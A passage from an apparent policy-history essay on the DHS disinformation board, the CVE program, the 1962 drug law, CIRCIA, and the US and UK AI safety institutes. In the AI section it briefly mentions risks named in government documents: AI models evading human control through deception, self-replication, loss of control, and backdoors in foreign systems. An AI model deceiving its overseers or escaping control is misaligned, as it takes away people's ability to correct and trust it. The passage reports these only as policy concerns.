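That was a fair question about someone who would have helped run the Board, but it mattered less than it seemed because the charter gave the director no power to rule on what was true. She would have proposed agendas, supervised a small staff and carried out the decisions of senior officials from the member agencies. Her past was easier to report than the program's design, as John Poindexter's had been with the Pentagon's betting market.

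### The civil-liberties objection

The more serious objection concerned what the Board covered, not its name or director. DHS used "disinformation" loosely, to include what CISA calls malinformation, which is information "based on fact" but taken out of context to mislead or harm. The Board's subject therefore included some true statements. Silvers and Vinograd wanted the department to respond only where there were "clear, objective facts", and their examples included medical evidence on COVID-19. But American officials had reversed their advice on masks within weeks in spring 2020, and a person who had contradicted the earlier advice would have been right.

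Grassley and Hawley also published briefing notes for a meeting between Silvers and two Twitter executives, planned for April 28, 2022. The notes describe it as a chance to discuss "operationalizing public-private partnerships". The senators could not tell whether the meeting took place. Another DHS document described giving technology companies information so that they could remove content under their own rules. A company may ignore such a tip, but it may think that unwise when the sender is a large federal department. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing lawful speech, and critics feared that officials could get much the same result by asking companies to remove it.

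This worry extended beyond the president's opponents. Three advocacy groups, Protect Democracy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute, wrote to Mayorkas on May 3, within a week of the announcement. When a panel advised him in July to drop the plan, Protect Democracy (2022) said all three groups agreed.

The Board's defenders could point out that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board*, it was meant to provide guardrails for work DHS had been doing for years, and that its charter gave seats to the department's privacy and civil rights offices. This defense is only half convincing, since those offices reported to the same Secretary as everyone else on the Board, and a body that makes the work safer may also expand it. Still, the critics mostly feared things the agencies could already do without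 a Board.

The Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation* recounts that Mayorkas had asked Michael Chertoff, who held his job under George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, Bill Clinton's deputy attorney general, to review the plan within 75 days. Their subcommittee of the department's advisory council saw no need for a separate board, but concluded that DHS must be able to deal with disinformation that threatens the country's security. Chertoff told The Washington Times (2022) that the department had no "red pencil to correct everything in the world". The full council agreed unanimously on August 24, and Mayorkas abolished the Board the same day. In a statement printed by HSToday (2022), the department promised to keep countering such threats.

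So the agencies kept the work but lost the body that was supposed to write common rules for it. The dispute continued in 2026, when Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, vowed to block the renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies when they share data on hacking unless CISA was banned from any work against online disinformation. According to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*, the law and the agency have no direct link.

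### The CVE list and the lapse that didn't happen

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalog of known software flaws. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, has run it since 1999 with federal money. Each flaw gets one number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a flaw in Log4j, widely used logging software. Software makers, scanners and government agencies can all use that number, so a hospital technician can tell that a published fix, a scan for unpatched machines and a warning of attacks concern the same flaw.

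In mid-April 2025 a MITRE executive, Yosry Barsoum, warned the CVE board, which advises the program, that the program's contract was about to run out. His letter, which quickly became public, said that national vulnerability databases, security companies' products, attack response and critical infrastructure, among other things, would deteriorate. MITRE said the website would stay up but no new flaws would enter the list after April 16, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025). CISA was facing deep cuts to its budget and staff at the time, and the department did not immediately comment.

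The protest came from people who used the list at work. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) describes "a frantic 24 hours" of warnings from security professionals. That Tuesday night, hours before the deadline, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that the agency called the program "invaluable" on Wednesday morning. CISA could extend the contract by itself, according to CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE*, so the extension needed no vote in Congress and no new negotiation.

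Even so, some users had lost confidence in the arrangement. Supporters of the program launched a CVE Foundation. Government Technology's *Cyber Program Gets Federal Funding Extension, New Home* predicted that the foundation would eventually take over the list, but it has not done so. In September 2025 Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, claimed in the title of a post that the agency had the "mandate, mission, and momentum" to lead the program.

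The 11 months ended in March 2026 without a second alarm. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had already renegotiated the contract. In January, the CVE board had heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the foundation, said the program used to compete for whatever money CISA had left over and now had money set aside for it. The contract's price and terms are secret even from the board. One member repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE refused.

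By then, the European Union's cybersecurity agency had launched a separate system for identifying flaws, though it still takes part in CVE. The security company VulnCheck had reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped.

### From a scare to a statute

Funding in the agency's budget is easier to withdraw than funding backed by a law, and the scare gave some members of Congress a reason to write such a law. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the plan in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* in June 2026, fourteen months after what he called a "contracting fiasco". Representatives Ramirez and Whitesides offered it as Amendment 812 to the yearly defense bill. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who once ran a section of CISA's vulnerability work, explained the amendment for his employer, the security company runZero (2026).

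The amendment would put the program under CISA by law and let its funding stay available until spent, whereas most federal funding expires. It would also replace the present board of 24, including three liaisons, with one of at most 15. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members but could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Beardsley liked much of this, including a board with real authority over the contractor. He worried that the board might become political, and that foreign users might set up rival numbering systems if the list openly became an arm of the US government.

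On June 30 the House rejected the rule that would have opened debate on the defense bill, so members did not reach the amendment, and the Senate's draft did not mention CVE. In August CISA officials were warning against rules too rigid for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In Kingdon's terms the scare opened an agenda window, but the quick rescue ended the worry about money and removed much of the pressure for a decision before Congress had a text.

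The list has grown faster than the program can keep it in order, partly because AI tools now find so many flaws. By mid-September 2026 it had gained more than 67,000 entries that year, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. CISA answered with a plan for a "Quality Era". Specialists interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) supported the plan's aims but doubted the details. One, Tom Alrich, complained that a growing share of new entries lack the machine-readable software identifier that scanners need to tell which products a flaw affects.

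### Why one survived

A program with many daily users is harder to end because they would quickly notice the loss. If the CVE program had stopped, security teams around the world would have noticed within days that new flaws had no numbers. When Mayorkas paused the Board, it disrupted nobody's daily work. Its supporters could offer only a future benefit, better rules for the department's own staff, while critics could warn of a future harm that sounded far worse.

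The CVE program's defenders could also describe it accurately in a few words, as a shared list of software flaws. Many of them sell products built on the list, so they had a commercial interest in it, but they had no stake in the contest between the political parties. The Board's chief defender was a cabinet secretary defending his own decision. Civil-liberties organizations, which might have vouched for the Board from outside, opposed it.

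Officials could reverse each decision on their own, which explains why both outcomes came quickly but not why one program was saved and the other lost. CISA could sign a contract option overnight, and Mayorkas could just as easily have restarted the Board after the pause. In each case, officials took the quickest way to end the criticism, which meant continuing the CVE program and stopping the Board.

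We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most, because the programs differed on nearly all of them. They also differed in ways unrelated to users. The Board dealt with speech, which divides the parties, while the CVE program had no organized opponents and seems to have nearly lapsed because of budget cuts or disorganization. A neglected program is easier to rescue than one under attack. The protest may not even have caused the rescue, since the option was already in the contract and CISA might have signed it that night anyway.

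A program may not need many users to survive, since one intelligence agency was enough to save parts of Total Information Awareness. A few users close to the official who signs the contract may protect a program as well as thousands of outside users. The CVE program's thousands of users learned it was in danger only because MITRE's letter became public, about a day before the deadline.

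## Proposals that were ready: drug regulation in 1962 and cyber incident reporting in 2022

Unlike anyone in Congress when the CVE contract nearly lapsed, Senator Estes Kefauver had a bill ready in 1962. He had worked for more than two years on this bill to regulate drug companies, and it was failing when a scandal over a sleeping pill revived it. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to plan the country's defense against hackers, published its proposals in March 2020, nine months before the news of a vast Russian hacking operation. Both efforts led to laws, but Kefauver's left out the part of his bill that he cared about most.

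### A bill about prices

In December 1959 Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who led the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on why medicines cost so much. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes an earlier federal report on antibiotics that had raised similar questions. By 1956 three manufacturers were making 47.4 percent of all antibiotics, and between a third and a half of the price went on marketing. The bill Kefauver introduced in April 1961 had six main parts, which fared very differently.

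- **Patent licenses.** After three years, the owner of a drug patent would have had to license it to any qualified competitor for a royalty of at most 8 percent. Congress dropped this.
- **Patents on variations.** A company that altered an old drug or combined two could have patented the result only if it worked better than the original. Congress dropped this too.
- **Proof of effect.** A company would have to show that a new drug worked before selling it. This became law.
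- **Factories.** Drug makers would have needed a federal license. The final law required them to register and submit to regular inspections.
- **Names.** Labels would have shown a drug's common name as large as the brand name, so that doctors could prescribe a cheaper version. Congress settled for half the size.
- **Advertising.** Advertisements to doctors would have to mention side effects. This became law.

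Since 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, had judged new drugs on safety alone, as RAPS's *FDA Marks Half Century of Regulation* explains. Kefauver wanted the bill on drug prices to also require proof that drugs worked, mainly because a patient who buys a pill that does nothing has overpaid at any price, and companies were earning a good deal from heavily advertised variations on old drugs.

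Few people listened to Kefauver, especially in Congress, according to the FDA's history. By June 1962 the patent clauses were gone from his bill. That month, Kennedy administration officials met with the staff of senior Judiciary Committee members and weakened much of what remained. They did not invite Kefauver, who denounced the result on the Senate floor.

### Why people believed Frances Kelsey

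Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that doctors in Europe also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, and the FDA assigned the application to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

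Under the 1938 law, a new drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. As each deadline approached, Kelsey had to find the application incomplete and ask for more information. According to Global Health NOW, she did not trust the company's safety data. After reading in a British medical journal that some long-term users had suffered nerve damage, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to birth defects, and Merrell then withdrew its application.

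Most Americans learned of this only on July 15, 1962, when Morton Mintz, tipped off by Kefauver's staff, told Kelsey's story on the front page of *The Washington Post*. In Birkland's account, officials learn of a focusing event no earlier than the public does, but here some officials had known for months, and Kefauver's aides helped choose when the public found out. The aides were acting as policy entrepreneurs, with a bill about to reach the Senate in a form Kefauver disliked.

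People believed Kelsey partly because she had doubted the drug before anyone could prove her right, as her letters to the company showed. She had no product to sell, had not campaigned for Kefauver's bill, and had received only complaints for her refusals. People could also see the harm the drug had done in Europe, where regulators had allowed it. Few regulators can make that comparison, because the public seldom sees the harm that a refusal prevents.

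She had stopped thalidomide with powers the FDA already had, so the drug industry might have argued against a new law by saying that the system had worked, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. That argument became much weaker when the FDA investigated what Merrell had done while awaiting approval. The company had sent the drug to 1,200 American physicians, including some who treated pregnant women, according to another FDA history. About 20,000 patients had taken it in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia calls an unregulated trial. The FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States. President Kennedy warned at a press conference that Americans might still have it in their medicine cabinets.

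### What the scandal carried through

Kefauver's bill then moved quickly. By the FDA's account, the agency drafted clauses to prevent another thalidomide and Kefauver added them. Both houses passed the final text unanimously on October 2, and Kennedy signed it on October 10, 87 days after Mintz's article. The new clauses gave the agency control over tests on patients, which it had lacked when Merrell was handing out samples. Drugs could no longer go on sale simply because the agency had missed a deadline, and companies had to report side effects they learned of later.

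Those clauses addressed the scandal, but the requirement to prove effectiveness did not, because thalidomide worked. Merrell could have shown that its pill put people to sleep, and in 1998 the FDA approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy. An effectiveness rule would have done little to keep it off the market in 1960. The requirement passed because it was already in the bill when Congress wanted a strong drug law. Senators who had just heard about babies with birth defects would not have wanted to explain a vote against more thorough drug testing.

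Public outrage over drug safety did not help the bill's patent clauses. Kefauver tried to restore compulsory licensing on the Senate floor in August, at the height of the scandal, and lost. The outrage gave his colleagues no reason to confront the industry over prices, and opponents could vote for the rest of the bill and still look tough on drug companies. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments therefore did little about drug prices, the problem Kefauver had set out to solve.

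The 1962 law's most important clause is still in force. The law defined the required proof as "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, which made controlled clinical trials the normal route to market. Fewer new drugs reached the market each year after 1962 than before, and economists still argue about how much of the decline the law caused. Congress had little time in the summer of 1962 to consider this possible effect.

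### From the Solarium Commission to CIRCIA

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in a defense law for 2019 and named it after a Cold War project on avoiding nuclear war. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, led it. At an event covered in Axios' *Federal report warns U.S. is unready for a cyberattack* (2020), King said the country was "getting killed by a thousand cuts".

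The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's March 2020 report made 82 recommendations, including a national law requiring companies that ran critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, to report cyber incidents. The commission argued that the government could not detect coordinated attacks because it had no reliable way to collect information on them. To win companies' cooperation, it proposed barring regulators from using a report to punish the company that filed it.

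In July the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff turned this recommendation into a four-page bill, one of 54 drafts in *Legislative Proposals* (2020). The commissioners did not edit or approve the drafts.

Two attacks then made the gap obvious. In December 2020 the public learned that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that thousands of agencies and companies had installed. The government found out from FireEye, a security company that had discovered the intruders in its own network and had no general legal duty to tell anyone. In May 2021 criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's computers. The company shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast and paid a ransom of over four million dollars. Thirteen days after that attack, the Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, called the commission's proposals a "commendable starting point"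 for legislation.

Even so, passing a law took another ten months. The House added a reporting requirement to the yearly defense bill in 2021, but negotiators dropped it. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and fear of attacks on American infrastructure made the matter more urgent, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The Senate passed a version within a week of the invasion. Congress put the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) into a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on March 15.

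| | Commission staff's draft, 2020 | CIRCIA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Infrastructure companies that the government has designated and notified | Infrastructure companies that fit a definition CISA must write |
| Deadline | 72 hours after learning that an incident may have happened | 72 hours after reasonably believing that one has |
| Ransom payments | No separate duty | 24 hours after paying |
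| Reports to other agencies | Do not count | Can count, if the agencies agree and the reports are similar |
| Use against the company | Regulators may not use the reports | Mostly the same |
| Enforcement | None | CISA can issue a subpoena and refer a refusal to the Justice Department |

The two texts are very similar, but some of the similarities are weak evidence that one drew on the other. The European Union's data protection law already had a 72-hour deadline, and the commission's staff took the limit on regulators almost word for word from the 2015 law on sharing data about hacking. The criteria for choosing companies are better evidence. Both texts consider how likely a malicious actor is to target a company and how an attack on it could affect national security, economic security, or public health and safety.

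The ransom clause fits the Colonial Pipeline attack, much as the FDA's clauses fitted thalidomide. In an earlier change, the commission's own staff left the Justice Department out of the draft, although the commission had wanted the department to help set the requirements. Congress gave the job to CISA. In March 2022 senior Justice Department officials objected publicly that the bill sidelined the FBI.

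### Did the government carry out 80 percent of the recommendations?

Advocates of preparing AI proposals before a crisis often point to the commission. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a post for people worried about AI, gabsherm writes that CIRCIA drew heavily on the commission's recommendations and that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of them over the following five years.

The number probably comes from the *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024), which counted 48 percent of the original 82 recommendations as fully implemented and another 32 percent as "nearing implementation", about 80 percent in total. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) counted 35 percent as fully implemented and 34 percent as nearing it. Nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations had lost that status, the first large reversal since the counts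 began. In August 2025, for example, the director of national intelligence shut an intelligence center that the commission had wanted Congress to strengthen.

The government had carried out about half of the recommendations at the peak and about a third by October 2025. These figures are generous, because a recommendation counts as implemented once Congress has passed it, the president has issued an order, or someone has taken other "definitive action", whether or not anything has changed in practice. The reporting law counts as fully implemented, though no company has yet had to file a report under it. The project that took over the commission's work does the grading, and its summary can overstate progress. Ma writes that more than three-quarters of a longer list of 116 recommendations are done or nearly done, but her own counts add up to 79, or 68 percent.

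Much of the commission's success also had nothing to do with SolarWinds. The defense bill for 2021 created a national cyber director, gave CISA the power to subpoena the identities of companies with vulnerable systems, and set up a joint planning office, all of which the commission had recommended. Both chambers had passed that bill by December 11, 2020, two days before the SolarWinds news broke. The defense bill offers a chance to pass such measures every year, and King and Gallagher both sat on the armed services committees that write it. For those recommendations, having members of Congress in charge of the commission and a bill that had to pass mattered more than a crisis.

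### Which parts survive

The post on pre-positioning claims that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people determine the content of crisis legislation "almost entirely". These two laws support a weaker version of that claim. The prepared texts gave Congress something to pass, but the events also led to clauses that neither sponsor had written, and Congress removed others that the sponsors wanted.

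In July 2020 the commission's staff also had a bill requiring companies to tell customers when hackers steal their personal data. The Heritage Foundation discussed it alongside the infrastructure bill in May 2021 and thought it would help replace a patchwork of state rules. The text was ready, and the problem was familiar because hackers had taken the records of tens of millions of Americans in earlier breaches. But SolarWinds involved espionage and Colonial Pipeline involved fuel supplies, and Congress passed the bill that fit those incidents. As of Ma's 2025 report, the country still had no comprehensive federal law on notifying consumers.

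Fit with the event cannot fully explain which clauses passed, since proof of effect did not fit thalidomide. Opposition also mattered. Kefauver's patent clauses threatened the drug companies' most valuable property. The commission's first draft proposed new House and Senate committees with exclusive control over cybersecurity, which would have taken power from existing committees. Ma found "no appetite" for this in Congress, and no hack has changed that. A clause seems able to pass with either a good fit or weak opposition but struggles with neither, though two laws are too few to establish a rule.

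Kefauver could at least add and defend clauses from inside the Senate. An outside group that supplies draft text has less control over it once legislators start to bargain, and its name may end up attached to a law that omits the draft's main purpose.

### The reporting rule in 2026

In CIRCIA, Congress left the hardest question, which companies had to report which incidents, for CISA to decide by the fall of 2025. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that it expected to cover more than 316,000 organizations. Industry objected, and lawmakers called the proposal too broad and burdensome. Jen Easterly, the agency's departing director, warned in January 2025 that conflicts with existing reporting rules could create a "recipe for dysfunction".

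CISA missed its deadline and moved the date to May 2026. In February it announced public meetings on "refining the scope and burden" of the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A lapse in the department's funding then delayed the meetings until June, as Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports. CISA missed the September target too. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, and the rule was still under review on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. If hackers repeated the SolarWinds operation today, a company in FireEye's position would still have no duty under CIRCIA to tell the government.

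The 1962 law was easier to put into effect because it added a test to an existing procedure. Every company with a new drug already had to apply to the FDA, so nobody had to work out whom the law covered. CISA had to define which companies and incidents were covered, and opponents could dispute each definition.

The text of the final rule is not public. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In October, the law firm Wiley advised companies in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* to take their remaining complaints, including those about who must report, to the White House. Many commenters on the 2024 proposal had asked for a narrower scope. The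 commission's staff had proposed one in 2020 that limited the duty to report to companies the government had designated and notified.

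## The AI safety institutes: founded in 2023, recast in 2025

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had published its proposals before the SolarWinds hack became public, but neither the American nor the British government had a comparable bill on advanced AI ready when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The AI safety institutes they set up over the next year rested on a presidential order, a departmental announcement and a British budget line, so in 2025 a new president and the British government could change them without a vote in Congress or Parliament.

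### Before ChatGPT

For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff analyzed 63 AI strategy documents, about 2,300 pages in total, that the US government had collected on its website. The documents dated from 2016 to 2020, and he recorded the problems, solutions and events mentioned in each paragraph. Forty documents mentioned at least one economic, military or technical event, such as an advance in AI capabilities. Only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, and such events made up about 4 percent of those he counted.

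Officials discussed ethics in 57 of the 63 documents but rarely tied it to anything that had gone wrong, despite scandals including wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars. They hardly mentioned warnings from famous people such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. Schiff did all the coding himself. He covered mainly executive agencies, so the scandals may have influenced members of Congress in ways he could not see. He also used a much looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's, which would exclude most of the technical and economic events.

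### An event without victims

ChatGPT meets part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Its release was sudden, nothing quite like it had happened before, and ministers learned of it when the public did. But it injured nobody, and no particular place or group suffered damage as the Alaskan coast had. At most it revealed that harm might come later, to people nobody could yet identify. Kingdon's looser use of the term fits better, because he also counted a policymaker's personal experience, and any minister could try ChatGPT.

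The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Like that release, the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 had hurt no one, but it alarmed Americans because of what it implied about Soviet rockets.

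Two open letters then followed the surprise with explicit warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Hawking had given much the same warning years earlier, but by 2023 millions of people had tried the technology, and some of those giving the warning were building it.

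No government took up the pause. Britain had already announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April, and ministers wanted to understand the technology before regulating it. The main decisions came within one week that autumn. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, and his Commerce Department announced an American AI Safety Institute two days later. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. On the second day it launched its own institute, which the prime minister had announced a week earlier (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The UK government listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among the institute's partners.

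### What each could legally do

Of the three, only Biden's order compelled companies to do anything. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers of such models had to tell the Commerce Department about:

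- their training plans and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No model known at the time had exceeded the higher threshold. Owners also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days, so the government would also learn of machines capable of training a model above the threshold.

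These provisions gave officials information but no power to block a training run or a release. Because Biden had acted by executive order, his successor could revoke the provisions without Congress. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reports routine, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

The American institute had even less authority. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), develop standards for testing models and support the department's tasks under the order. The department reported that the institute had staff and a consortium of about 280 members within a year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release.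 A White House adviser quoted by the department called the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, "a key contributor" to the order. That work qualified her for the job under Biden but also tied the institute to him.

The British institute would test advanced models and do research on making them safer. It was, in DSIT's words, "not a regulator". It would have no responsibility for release decisions and would never certify a model as safe. DSIT promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute had no statutory basis, and it could test a company's model only if the company agreed.

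In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the UK institute had failed to get access to some developers' models before release, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee thought this broke the agreement made at Bletchley and asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused access.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On November 17, 2023, two weeks after the summit, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Unusually, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business so that the public interest could come before profit. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

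Partly because two directors had ties to effective altruism, a label opponents also used against other safety advocates, many commentators concluded that people worried about AI risk had tried to stop a successful company. The board had given no such reason. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that week, said publicly that the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. Like DARPA when senators attacked its betting market, the board explained very little, and other people's explanations prevailed.

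The damage the episode did to safety advocates is hard to measure. It probably made them easier to portray as reckless with other people's companies. But neither government slowed its work, and over the next nine months the American institute hired its director and signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Advocates of public oversight also gained an argument, because the industry's best-known private safeguard had failed within a week when staff and investors opposed it.

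### From the revocation to the renamings

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. It was item (ggg) in a long list of Biden's decisions in section 2 of the revoking order, according to the legal database CounselStack. Three days later Trump signed a second order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The second order did not mention the institute, whose work could continue or end depending on how officials interpreted that policy. Kelly left the institute in February.

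On February 11 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting, that he had not come to discuss AI safety and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, the Los Angeles Times reports in *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a rejection of "risk-averse" European rules.

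Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI because the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* (2025). On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that its work "won't change". But the same announcement removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and added a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

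DSIT's founding paper had put both safety and security in scope, so Ian Hogarth, the chair of the institute, was only partly right when he said its focus had been on security from the start. The paper listed four priorities for testing: misuse, harms to society (including biased outputs), weak safeguards and loss of control over AI systems. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told UKAuthority that the government appeared to be pivoting from "safety" to "national security". The headline in *Fortune*, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), went further than Kyle had. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the MP who chaired the Commons science committee that the danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that "we cannot afford to ignore" such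 risks.

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would look for backdoors in rival countries' systems. It would also help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a testing body.

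### What was left at the end of 2025

| | Before 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report on powerful models (US) | Compulsory under Biden's order | Gone |
| Government testing of models (both countries) | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer |
| Risks named for testing (US) | Biological weapons, software flaws, influence on events, self-replication | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, flaws in rivals' AI |
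| Risks named for testing (UK) | Misuse, harms to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with loss of control still a concern; no work on bias or free speech |
| "Safety" in the name | Both institutes | Neither institute |

The institutes kept testing AI models after dropping "safety" from their names. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The website of Britain's AI Security Institute lists a new research agreement with Google DeepMind and a study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people. Persuasion was also on the 2023 list, so some work on social effects continued under the new name. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had more than a hundred technical staff (*Building a Safer, More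 Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan 2026).

Paulo Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming marked a deeper change, from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's list of tasks supports him particularly on deception. Biden's order had named deception that lets a model evade human control as a danger, while Lutnick's list mentioned covert behavior only in the systems of foreign adversaries. His "such as" left room for other risks, but a risk that nobody has yet demonstrated is hard to call "demonstrable". Still, the United States kept an office that could test models, and it was in place when the next large AI incident occurred in July 2026.

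### Why interest fell

A change of government explains the American revocation well, since the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order. The change of government in Britain explains much less, because Labour kept the institute that the Conservatives had founded and renamed it only after seven months in office. Kyle announced the new name three days after Vance's speech, in a city where Vance was due to speak that week. The timing and place suggest that he had Washington in mind, though no document shows it. He told Parliament that he changed the name because the new one matched what the public expected of such a body.

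Competition with China is a weaker explanation for the revocation. DeepSeek released the model that shook American markets on the day Trump revoked the order, too late to have caused a decision his party had promised six months earlier. The rivalry was also old. Schiff found discussion of AI's geopolitical side in 37 of his 63 documents, all written before 2021. Competition does help explain what CAISI kept, because an administration that wants to beat China has a use for people who can test Chinese models.

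Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the AI think tank KIRA, blamed the advocates' own choices. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published seven weeks before the revocation, Leicht (2024) argued that the window had been too small for their ambitions. They wanted rules against dangers that mostly did not exist yet, such as models that help to start an epidemic. To win those rules, they had to describe the dangers vividly, and their caveats got lost in short meetings and press coverage. When tests suggested that the models then available added little to the biological threat, the advocates who had stressed it lost credibility. Such rules are also easy to oppose because they bring paperwork at once and benefits only later, if at all.

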